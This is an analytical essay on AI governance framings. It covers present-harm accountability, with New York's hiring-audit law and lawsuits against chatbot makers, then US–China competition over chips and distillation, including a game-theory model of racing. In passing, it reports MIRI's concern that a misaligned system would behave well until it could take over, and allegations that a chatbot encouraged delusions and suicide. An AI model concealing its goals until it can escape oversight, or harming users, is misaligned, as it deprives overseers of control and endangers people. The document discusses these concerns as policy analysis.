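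The last objection concerns the power of AI companies. Some critics think talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, a claim researchers have tested experimentally. These critics often add that such talk flatters and enriches the companies. Expensive rules can protect large firms, and a system of charters and a few monitored sites would concentrate the technology in fewer hands. Anthropic is helping to write the rules it would have to follow. SB 53 partly avoids protecting large firms because its costs fall on the biggest developers and not on small ones. Employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the Sanders bill, which would threaten their employers' business, so self-interest does not explain all the support for strict rules.

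The worry about experts is harder to answer. A board that advises on whether humanity faces extinction would have enormous influence, and most citizens could not check its reasoning. Requiring public consent, as the 2025 call does, would limit that influence. But the short text does not specify who would measure "strong public buy-in" or whether people outside the country that builds the system would have a say.

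## The argument from present accountability and the institutions it supports

Advocates of the accountability framing start with people whom AI has already harmed. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to pause, which cited "Stochastic Parrots", an early warning about large language models. Three days later, four researchers who had co-written "Stochastic Parrots" replied through the DAIR Institute, a research organisation that Timnit Gebru founded. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) objected that the letter dwelt on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers and the mass taking of other people's data. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Margaret Mitchell, one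 of the four, as calling the ability to ignore active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, is more conciliatory. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp accept that AI poses long-term risks but object to how much attention hypothetical superintelligence gets when highly capable models already need governing.

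### Harm, blame and the means to object

The people harmed are identifiable. Gebru and colleagues list immigrants who face automated border surveillance, workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of generative systems, artists whose work companies took, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills.

The argument also traces these harms to human decisions. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," Gebru and colleagues write, and they think describing software as a mind helps its makers escape blame. Müller and Spielkamp object to treating superintelligence as inevitable for a similar reason, since governments could choose to promote or avoid it like any other outcome. Public agencies make harmful choices too. In *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026), Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations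 says a data centre in Memphis had terrible effects on people living nearby. An existing permit process would have protected them, Duffy said, but it was set aside in the rush to build.

Finally, people who suffer these harms often lack information about what happened, legal standing to complain, and any remedy if they succeed. In *Reclaiming Worker Power in the Age of AI*, Sam Levine (2026), who runs New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), illustrates the lack of information with a boycott from 1902. A few dominant meatpackers had pushed the price of kosher meat on the Lower East Side from 12 to 18 cents a pound. Everyone could see the new price, some 20,000 people joined the protest, and within weeks the price was down to 14 cents. If an app had quoted each customer a different price, the organisers would have had no single price to put on their flyers. A job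 applicant rejected by software is in a similar position, because she sees neither her own score nor anyone else's.

Müller and Spielkamp also reject the expected-loss calculation that ranks extinction above present harms. They point out that the probabilities of AI catastrophe are experts' opinions, whereas the odds of a coin toss come from repeated trials. They hold that a benefit elsewhere can't simply outweigh the violation of a basic right. But a government that respected every right would still have to decide how to divide its inspectors between hiring software and frontier models, and it couldn't do that from a list of rights alone.

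### Institutions for a rejected applicant

Suppose a retailer buys software to screen job applications, and the software rejects a woman who spent two years caring for a parent. The table shows what each premise of the accountability argument would lead its advocates to build.

| Premise | Institution | What it would do in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in use harm identifiable people | Impact assessment | Before buying, the retailer asks carers and other likely applicants what could go wrong |
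| | Independent audit | An outsider compares how often the software rejects different groups |
| Firms and agencies cause the harm by their choices | Liability | The retailer or the vendor pays if the software discriminated illegally |
| | Option to refuse | Workers or legislators can keep the software out altogether |
| People harmed lack information, standing and remedy | Disclosure | The woman learns that software scored her, and on what |
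| | Right to contest | Someone with the power to reverse the decision reviews it |

AI Now, a research institute in New York, described an early form of impact assessment for government in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), by Dillon Reisman and colleagues. A public agency would assess its automated systems, tell the public about them, let outside researchers examine them, and give people a way to challenge an inadequate assessment or an unfair use. AlgorithmWatch is developing tools for fundamental rights impact assessments, which the EU's AI Act will require for some high-risk systems. Müller and Spielkamp want assessors to draw on diverse views and acknowledge the limits of their methods.

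Most of these institutions work badly alone. The woman cannot contest a decision if she does not know that software made it. Liability also depends on records. Under a negligence rule, an injured person must show that a company was careless, which is hard for someone who can't inspect the software. Strict liability removes the need to show carelessness, but the injured person must still prove that a defect caused the injury.

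Every option except refusal assumes that someone will use the system. San Francisco chose refusal in 2019, when it barred its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition.

### Testimony as evidence

The accountability framing gives affected communities a central role partly for democratic reasons. Gebru and colleagues agree with the pause letter that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI, but they would not leave those decisions to academics either, because many academics depend on Silicon Valley for money. They want the people most affected to have a say.

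Those people also know things that developers do not. Testing a chatbot's answers would not reveal that the workers who filtered its output were traumatised, so someone had to report it. Local knowledge also matters. When AlgorithmWatch examined chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation in Germany and Switzerland, it found that the safeguards did not effectively recognise and protect regional candidates.

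One person's testimony can establish that a harm is possible, but not how common it is. A rejected applicant usually cannot know whether the software, a recruiter or a stronger rival was responsible, and people who never learn that a system judged them will not testify at all. Testimony is therefore most useful for deciding what to investigate, and investigators then have to measure how often the harm occurs.

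### What a selection-rate audit measures

In hiring, auditors usually count how many applicants from each group the software advances. Suppose 200 people from group A and 200 from group B apply, and the software selects 60 from A and 42 from B.

- Selection rate for A: 60 ÷ 200 = 30%
- Selection rate for B: 42 ÷ 200 = 21%
- Impact ratio: 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes the four-fifths guideline, the usual benchmark in US employment law. Federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.70 is below that threshold, and the software would have had to select six more people from group B to reach 0.80. The guideline is only a rule of thumb, so illegal discrimination can be absent when the ratio is below 0.80 and present when it is higher.

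In this example, the software selects people from B about 30 percent less often than people from A. If it had no tendency to favour either group, a gap this large would appear only about one time in twenty. In a smaller sample, with 6 of 20 selected from A and 4 of 20 from B, the ratio would be even lower, at 0.67, but a difference of two people could easily be luck.

The ratio does not explain the gap. Group B's applicants might have had less relevant experience, or the software might have penalised something irrelevant to the job, such as a career break. The ratio also leaves out people who never applied and what a recruiter did with the software's list. Software that picked 2 of 200 people at random from each group would score 1.00 but be useless for finding suitable applicants.

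Missing data can greatly change the ratio. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far it could move if all the applicants of unknown race or sex belonged to one group. Suppose another 50 people applied in the example without stating their group, and all were from B. If the software rejected them all, B's selection rate would be 42 ÷ 250, or 16.8 percent, and the ratio 0.56. If it selected them all, the rate would be 92 ÷ 250, or 36.8 percent, and the ratio 1.23. The true ratio is probably well inside that range, but an auditor who reported 0.70 without mentioning the 50 would overstate its precision.

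### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City made this calculation compulsory for some employers. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer may not use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year for unequal results by race and sex. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, people can complain to the department if an employer breaches any of these duties. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

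The law gives employers a lot of discretion. It sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without violating it, though someone suing under anti-discrimination law might be able to use the figure. Its notice rules let a candidate ask for another selection process, but employers need not provide one unless some other law requires it, so a candidate's only sure way to refuse the software is not to apply. The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies using identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring.

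For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search for the documents the law requires, as job seekers would, in October and November 2023. The students spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers, and they and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 267 of the employers had New York City jobs open at the time, and those employers accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the rest of the job market.

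These figures do not show that 95 percent of employers broke the law. A company for which the students found no audit might not use such software, might have decided that the law did not apply to it, might have emailed its notices to applicants, or might have hidden its audit somewhere the students did not look. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance", because outsiders can count only the employers that comply. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not cover them. Another used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York City jobs, an effect of the law that the city perhaps did not intend.

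The published results looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths guideline. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer has a reason to keep a bad result private, since it could become evidence in a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers published selectively, but their results are what one would expect if employers did.

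Gerchick and colleagues later gathered all 116 published audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are more compatible than they look, because the reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each, so a tool could score above 0.8 on nearly all of them and still fall short for one group. Gerchick and colleagues also found serious faults in the audits. In 83 percent, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Some auditors tested software on invented applicants with randomly generated scores, and others pooled data from several employers, so readers could not tell how any one company's hiring had turned out.

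The department in charge, DCWP, was poorly prepared. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Mayuga told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and favoured an "education-first approach". She also said it had received few complaints.

In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of DCWP's work on the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The city's telephone helpline misdirected 75 percent of the auditors' test calls. The auditors made only 12 such calls, according to a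 technology vendor's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, which also reports two complaints in two years. The comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that applicants often do not know that AI is screening them. If so, the number of complaints is a poor measure of how many employers break the law.

Wright and colleagues blame the law's design, which leaves employers to decide whether they are covered, gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, and does not let job seekers sue. The comptroller put more of the blame on the department. The 17 potential problems support the comptroller's view, since a more careful reader found them in documents that were already public. But reviewing public documents can't uncover problems at employers that publish nothing, and finding those would probably require changing the law.

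DCWP accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. DLA Piper reports that it promised to route complaints properly, train staff, and, where appropriate, interview companies and ask them to demonstrate their tools. Levine took over the department in 2026 with a reputation for aggressive enforcement. However, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026), given to the City Council in March, lists the department's cases and includes none under Local Law 144. It also describes a $38.9 million settlement with Starbucks under a law on work schedules, so the department can win large cases against large employers. When Levine testified again in May, DCWP was authorised to employ 561 people, its highest number ever, but he still mentioned no case under the hiring law.

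More may be coming. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November warning to clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. In October the mayor announced a bill that would address the lack of standing more directly by letting individuals sue over unfair, deceptive and abusive business practices (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani to Introduce POWER Act Allowing New Yorkers to Sue*, 2026). Lawyers writing in Law360's *NYC Power Act May Spur Algorithmic Pricing And Other Suits* consider its passage uncertain.

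The city has a similar weakness in disclosing its own use of AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to say which tools they use. The latest annual list of these tools was the longest yet, which could mean that agencies are using more AI or reporting more of it.

### Lawsuits and a bankruptcy

Holding an AI company liable does not require a new AI law, since any company that misleads its customers can face a suit. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) describes complaints that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage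 suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

These are allegations, and causation will be difficult to prove. In a suicide case, a court has to ask what the person would have done without the chatbot, and the defendant can point to illness, family trouble or other influences. But American lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal documents, such as test results and staff warnings, that bereaved parents could not otherwise obtain. An attorney general can also ask for product changes that protect people who never sued. New York's attorney general now has a unit to protect residents from harm by AI, according to Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down* (2026).

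Character.AI shows what can happen when a defendant runs out of money. The company, whose service lets users talk to artificial companions, had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. It was once worth more than $1 billion, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Futurism, October 2026), which reported its bankruptcy on October 12. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

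A bankrupt company's creditors share whatever is left, often after secured lenders are paid, so a family with a strong case may recover only a fraction of its claim. The threat of a lawsuit also restrains a company less if its owners know they can lose no more than they invested. Legislators could require AI companies to carry insurance or let victims seek compensation from a richer partner. Compulsory insurance would partly regulate companies before any harm occurs, because an insurer would want to know about the risks before selling a policy.

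The bankruptcy also created a dispute over users' private conversations. TechSpot reported in November that forty-two attorneys general had objected to a sale of the chats. Character.AI announced in December that the service would keep running and that user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The attorneys general may have helped secure that exception, but the company's announcement does not show that they did.

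### Irreversible harm and unmeasured harm

People who fear catastrophic misalignment object that remedies after the fact, such as fines and refunds, are useless against a harm that nobody can undo. Both framings had advocates at a City Council hearing in October 2026. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, said humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI and could become extinct. Levine, whose strategy, set out the week before, emphasised enforcing existing laws, also spoke.

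Advocates of accountability can answer that much of their programme applies before harm occurs. An impact assessment, an audit or a refusal can stop a system from going into use. The prospect of liability can also make a company more careful, provided it expects to survive and to pay. No company would survive extinction to pay for it, and the Character.AI bankruptcy suggests that companies may be unable to pay for much smaller harms. Some present harms, such as the death of a child, are also irreversible, so the people suing chatbot companies have as much reason as anyone to want rules that apply before release.

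Kubzansky, who heads the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network, made a broader reply in a 2024 essay. He argues that society cannot guard against AI's long-term risks without confronting its present ones, and wants institutions that limit harm "by design, and not after the fact". On this view, governing today's systems trains the inspectors and builds the legal powers that officials will need later. This is plausible, because a government that cannot find out which companies use hiring software is unlikely to manage a superintelligence project well. But passing a law does not by itself create the expertise. DCWP lacked it when Local Law 144 passed and, by its commissioner's account, still lacked it three and a half years later. Skill in auditing hiring software would also be of limited use in looking for hidden goals in a frontier model.

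Müller and Spielkamp offer another reason to put present harms first. Human rights violations might weaken democracy, which could leave governments unable to cooperate against a threat to everyone. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as one through misalignment, but concede that it would take empirical research to show that such routes are systematically neglected.

Complaints, audits and lawsuits could reveal a dangerous pattern early enough for officials to act if smaller failures come before a catastrophe. But if MIRI is right that a dangerous system would behave well until it could take over, they would not expose the danger in time.

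The other half of the objection is that audits check only what someone has already decided to measure. Audits under Local Law 144, for example, cover race and sex but not age or disability, and auditors can omit a racial group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. For tools that produce scores, auditors compare how many people in each group score above the median, but an employer might interview only the top 5 percent, where the difference between groups could be much larger.

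Gerchick and colleagues would repair audits by covering more groups, requiring a standard format and storing every report in a public archive that employers could not quietly alter. AI Now went further in *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023), warning that reliance on audits can entrench the industry's power and draw attention away from more structural measures. Investigations that begin with complaints can find harms that no auditor thought to measure, as they did with the workers who filtered chatbots' output. But they cannot find a harm before someone has suffered it, so somebody also has to run tests based on a theory of what might go wrong.

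## The argument from strategic competition and the institutions it supports

Advocates of the competition framing consider the time taken by licences and audits dangerous, because a rival state could use it to catch up. The main official statement of this view in the United States is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presents a more theoretical version. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence statement on extinction, so the same person can worry about both rival states and misaligned AI.

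### Falling behind as the primary harm

The argument starts from the power that AI could give a state. According to the White House, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Hendrycks and colleagues think in terms of relative power. A state can become less secure if its rival acquires a weapon it cannot counter, even if it keeps all its own weapons. For example, a country whose AI could break into all of its rival's military networks could win concessions just by threatening to use it. Strategists call a lead that large a "decisive strategic advantage".

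The argument also requires a close rival. If the United States led by only a few months, spending a year on safety rules could put it behind, whereas with a ten-year lead it would still be far ahead. The White House believes that the United States leads in models, computing hardware and data centres, but warns that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid.

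The primary harm is therefore falling behind, and perhaps having to obey whoever is ahead. Advocates judge other harms partly by how they affect the contest. Ohlhausen, Ferris and colleagues report in *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan* that President Trump argued at the plan's launch that AI developers could not pay for every article or book their models learn from, saying "China's not doing it." Advocates of the accountability framing believe unpaid writers have a claim to a remedy, but advocates of strategic competition treat paying them as a cost that the rival avoids.

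Chinese officials describe the problem differently in public. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Guo was responding to Amodei, who had said that democracies should slow AI development only as far as they could without losing their lead over China. In the same article, Xin Qiang of Fudan University warns against using AI governance to lock in existing advantages or hold back other countries. This is also an argument about relative power, made from the position of the country that is behind. China's cabinet, the State Council, was more direct in its 2017 plan for AI, which called the technology a new focus of international competition and aimed to make China the world's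 main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

### From rivalry to controls, subsidies and light rules

If power depends on compute, an obvious step is to keep compute away from the rival. The White House proposes stricter enforcement of chip export controls, possibly using chips that can verify their location, and new controls on parts for the machines that make chips. These controls fail if another country sells the same goods, so the White House would press allies to adopt them too, using tariffs if necessary. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to require exporters of advanced chips to have licences.

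A rival that steals a model's weights gets the benefit of its training without buying the chips. The White House wants defence and homeland security officials to help developers guard against hackers and disloyal employees. It also wants military and intelligence data centres that can withstand attacks by the most capable states. Hendrycks and colleagues add that terrorists could use a stolen model to design a virus or attack computer networks. Because this would endanger both rivals, they have some reason to cooperate on security.

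A country that denies chips to others needs a secure supply of its own. Most of the best chips come from Taiwan, which China claims, so Hendrycks and colleagues favour subsidies for domestic factories. The White House would keep funding chip factories with fewer conditions, open federal land to data centres and power plants, and loosen environmental permitting rules. It also wants the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively and to arrange priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. Hendrycks and colleagues particularly emphasise drones.

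People who see AI as a strategic competition can see domestic rules as help for the enemy. The White House asked agencies to find and repeal regulations that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when they award AI-related funding. It also ordered a review of the Federal Trade Commission's earlier investigations, to make sure they do not advance theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". The order weakens a consumer protection body that advocates of accountability rely on. Hendrycks and colleagues also prefer light-touch law.

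Some of the White House's measures also fit the misalignment framing. The White House would fund research into how models produce their outputs and how people can control them, because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. It would also test American frontier models for dangerous abilities, because adversaries will probably have similar models soon. MIRI could welcome both measures, but the reasons behind them affect when the work would stop. An army might end the research once its commanders trusted a system, whereas MIRI worries most about systems that have earned trust by behaving well. Hendrycks and colleagues also recognise that rivalry makes governments more willing to risk losing control of AI if the alternative is losing to another state.

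The two texts differ on whether a state should seek dominance in AI. In the White House plan, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Hendrycks and colleagues reject a bid for monopoly, because a rival that saw it coming would have strong reason to sabotage it. They also reject a moratorium and a hands-off policy. Instead, they propose a form of deterrence they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each state would know that a bid for dominance could provoke cyberattacks on its data centres, or even missile strikes. Fear of a rival can therefore support either a race or mutual restraint, depending on how the rival is likely to respond.

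*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats this kind of deterrence as promising because it would slow both sides. But deterrence would probably delay advanced AI rather than stop it, and it could lead to war. If laboratories became too secure to hack, only the threat of missiles would remain. This is a problem for *Superintelligence Strategy*, because many of the measures that protect model weights from theft would also prevent sabotage.

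### Whose security counts

The White House calls American workers central to its AI policy and promises that AI will complement their work instead of replacing it. It puts allies second, provided they build on American technology and follow American export controls. Much of the evidence about the AI race comes from intelligence agencies, which the White House asks to track foreign frontier projects and compare how quickly each country's security services adopt AI. The government competes in its citizens' name, but they usually cannot check these assessments.

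Chinese citizens appear in this argument mainly as part of a rival state, although they would also suffer if a race ended in war or a loss of control. People in unaligned countries appear as customers or possible smugglers. The interests of citizens in the leading state can also come second. A family beside a data centre in Memphis belongs to the nation whose security is at stake, but the faster permits that help the nation compete may give the family less protection.

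### Racing as a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

Game theory helps explain why two governments might race even if both would prefer not to. Suppose states A and B each choose to race or hold back. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better. A's result comes first in each pair.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 30, 30 | 10, 40 |
| A races | 40, 10 | 20, 20 |

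If B holds back, A gets 40 by racing and 30 by holding back. If B races, A gets 20 by racing and 10 by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 20 each, although they could have had 30 each by holding back.

Now suppose both governments come to believe that racing could produce a misaligned superintelligence, and that each would lose 100 points if it did. They put the chance at 20 percent if one state races and 25 percent if both do, so each state's expected loss is 20 or 25 points. Subtracting these losses from the payoffs in the first table gives a different game.

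| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 30, 30 | −10, 20 |
| A races | 20, −10 | −5, −5 |

If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too, getting 30 instead of 20. If B races, A still does better by racing, getting −5 instead of −10. Economists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that B will.

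The smaller the danger, the more A must trust B to hold back. If the chance of catastrophe was 12 percent with one racer and 17 percent with two, A would need to be about 71 percent confident that B would hold back. If the chance with one racer fell below 10 percent and a second racer still added 5 percentage points, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

This works only if both governments believe in the danger. If only A does, B still sees the payoffs in the first table and races. A then races too, because it gets −5 by racing and −10 by holding back. A government can therefore be sincerely afraid of misalignment and race anyway, unless a second racer adds a lot of danger. If A's joining the race raised the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 35 percent, A would get −15 by racing, which is worse than −10, and should hold back even though B races.

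The two games require different institutions. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking a promise to hold back, so an agreement needs penalties. With the numbers in the first table, a penalty of more than 10 points for racing would be enough. It might come from sanctions or from the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. A government that cannot arrange penalties has good reason to build faster and deny chips to its rival. In a stag hunt, neither side wants to cheat as long as it expects the other to hold back, so they need reassurance most. Inspectors could count chips, and scientists from both countries could share test results. Those results would also help persuade a government that doubted the danger.

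Real states choose repeatedly, and can race a little or a lot. Repetition can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that cheats today can expect retaliation tomorrow. But the threat of retaliation won't deter a state that expects to win a decisive strategic advantage by cheating once. The belief that AI will bring such an advantage therefore weakens one of the main reasons to hope for cooperation.

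### Export controls and copied models in 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. On November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department formally rescinded most of the rule and issued new controls, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

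The new rule covers rented computing. A Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could still use them remotely in a data centre abroad. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. That limit is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by spreading work across several sites. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions.

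The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of concern that buyers there might pass them on. Qualifying companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting, so an American company and a Brazilian one could build identical data centres in São Paulo and face different rules. The roughly 600 million people in those five countries cannot vote for the officials who make these decisions.

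Other parts of the controls follow the argument less closely. The Commerce Department removed the export classification for model weights, even though guarding weights is central to the case for competing. One possible reason is that the White House also wants American open models, whose weights anyone can download, to become global standards. A state can seek influence by spreading its technology or by withholding it, and viewing AI governance as a competition does not determine which is better for a given model.

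Ten days before the chip rule took effect, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed another control until January 10, 2027. That control would extend export restrictions to affiliates of certain blacklisted companies. The government had first suspended it in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. American officials may have judged that the concessions they got in return, including relief from Chinese controls on rare earths, mattered more for security. Even so, the suspension shows that a government can trade away a control it adopted for national security.

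Chip controls do little to stop distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger American one. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, September 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks in July. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

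China proposed its own controls on October 16. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) describes a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use it through a website, app or programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

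American leaders say they are in a race and Chinese officials condemn that language, but both governments use export controls. This counts against the idea that a government's stated definition of the problem determines its institutions. It counts less against the idea that officials' private beliefs determine them, since the State Council's 2017 plan also described AI as an international competition. China may also be responding to American controls, in which case American policy explains its choice of instrument better than any definition does.

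### Does talk of a race create one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made an early version of this criticism in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They argued that race rhetoric could be dangerous even if no race was under way, because it could make governments feel insecure, discourage careful discussion and start a real race.

How much this matters depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk changes nothing, because racing is best whatever the other side does. In a stag hunt, it could determine whether the two sides race. If speeches about Chinese ambition led an American president to put the chance of China holding back at 20 percent instead of 40, the president's best choice in the second table would change from holding back to racing. Chinese officials listening to the same speeches might conclude the same about the United States.

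The cold war offers a partial precedent. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead, but the country still went on to deploy about a thousand Minuteman missiles. The case shows that false beliefs about a rival can take hold, and suggests that correcting them may not stop a build-up.

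A more specific criticism is that companies and politicians use talk of a race to argue against regulation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, gives examples. OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". When Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, supporters said that the United States would otherwise lose to China. Abiri argues that sacrificing regulation to win the race makes sense only if three things are true: extra speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows innovation, and the lead improves security by more than the missing safeguards reduce it.

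Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. This is good evidence that a lead is hard to keep, but a short lead could still be valuable, particularly if AI speeds up AI research and a few months' advantage grows. Abiri's evidence that rules can help innovation is weaker, because much of it comes from research on environmental regulation. A car maker that has to cut emissions may design a better engine, but a frontier developer that needs permission to train a model may only be delayed.

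The case for deregulation is most vulnerable on the third condition. Abiri points out that abandoning oversight could make it easier for hostile groups to get help with biological weapons. A rule requiring developers to guard their weights would slow them down, but it would keep those weights from China. Someone who cares only about winning should therefore want some strict rules at home, and in June 2026 the US government did use export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models.

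Military use raises the same problem. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that developers use the supposed arms race to justify lower safety standards for military AI, and that unreliable systems could leave American forces weaker. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped develop the Hiroshima bomb. During the arms race with the Soviet Union, Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He also thought that in a democracy engineers should measure the risk and society should decide how much is acceptable. Since the proposed limit was for power stations, it shows that a country can regulate civilian technology during an arms race, but it is weak evidence of how strictly a country would regulate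 weapons.

Advocates of competition reply that the rivalry is real however it is described. Both governments restrict exports, and a state that holds back while its rival races gets the worst result in both tables. Chinese state media also have an interest in persuading Americans that controls on China are a mistake. Chen reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson made a milder version of this argument in September 2026, accepting the need for "guardrails" but calling the loss of America's edge a "national security threat".

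This is a good reply to anyone who thinks kinder language would end the contest, but it doesn't show that adopting a particular rule would mean losing it. Suppose an American company leads by six months and must test each model for a month before release. If its researchers can keep working on the next model during the test, the company loses a month of sales and public use but little of its technical lead. A ban on training would set it back much further. People who talk of a race tend to treat both rules as the same kind of burden.

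The risk of American restraint also depends on how China is catching up. If American officials are right that distillation is the main reason, Chinese progress depends on having American models to copy, so a slowdown in the United States would slow China as well. If Chinese laboratories are advancing mostly through their own research, a slowdown would lose the United States more of its lead, and stopping distillation would do less to protect that lead. Officials who call distillation the main cause and also say that the United States cannot risk slowing down still have to explain how China would keep catching up without new American models to copy.

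## The argument from distributive justice and the institutions it supports

AI can shift money, power and pollution from one group to another without malfunctioning or breaking a law. Even if the United States kept its lead over China, its AI models stayed under control, and every company that used them passed its audits, advocates of the distributive framing would still ask who received the income, who had to live beside the data centres, and who had a say.

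### Four disputes about who gets what

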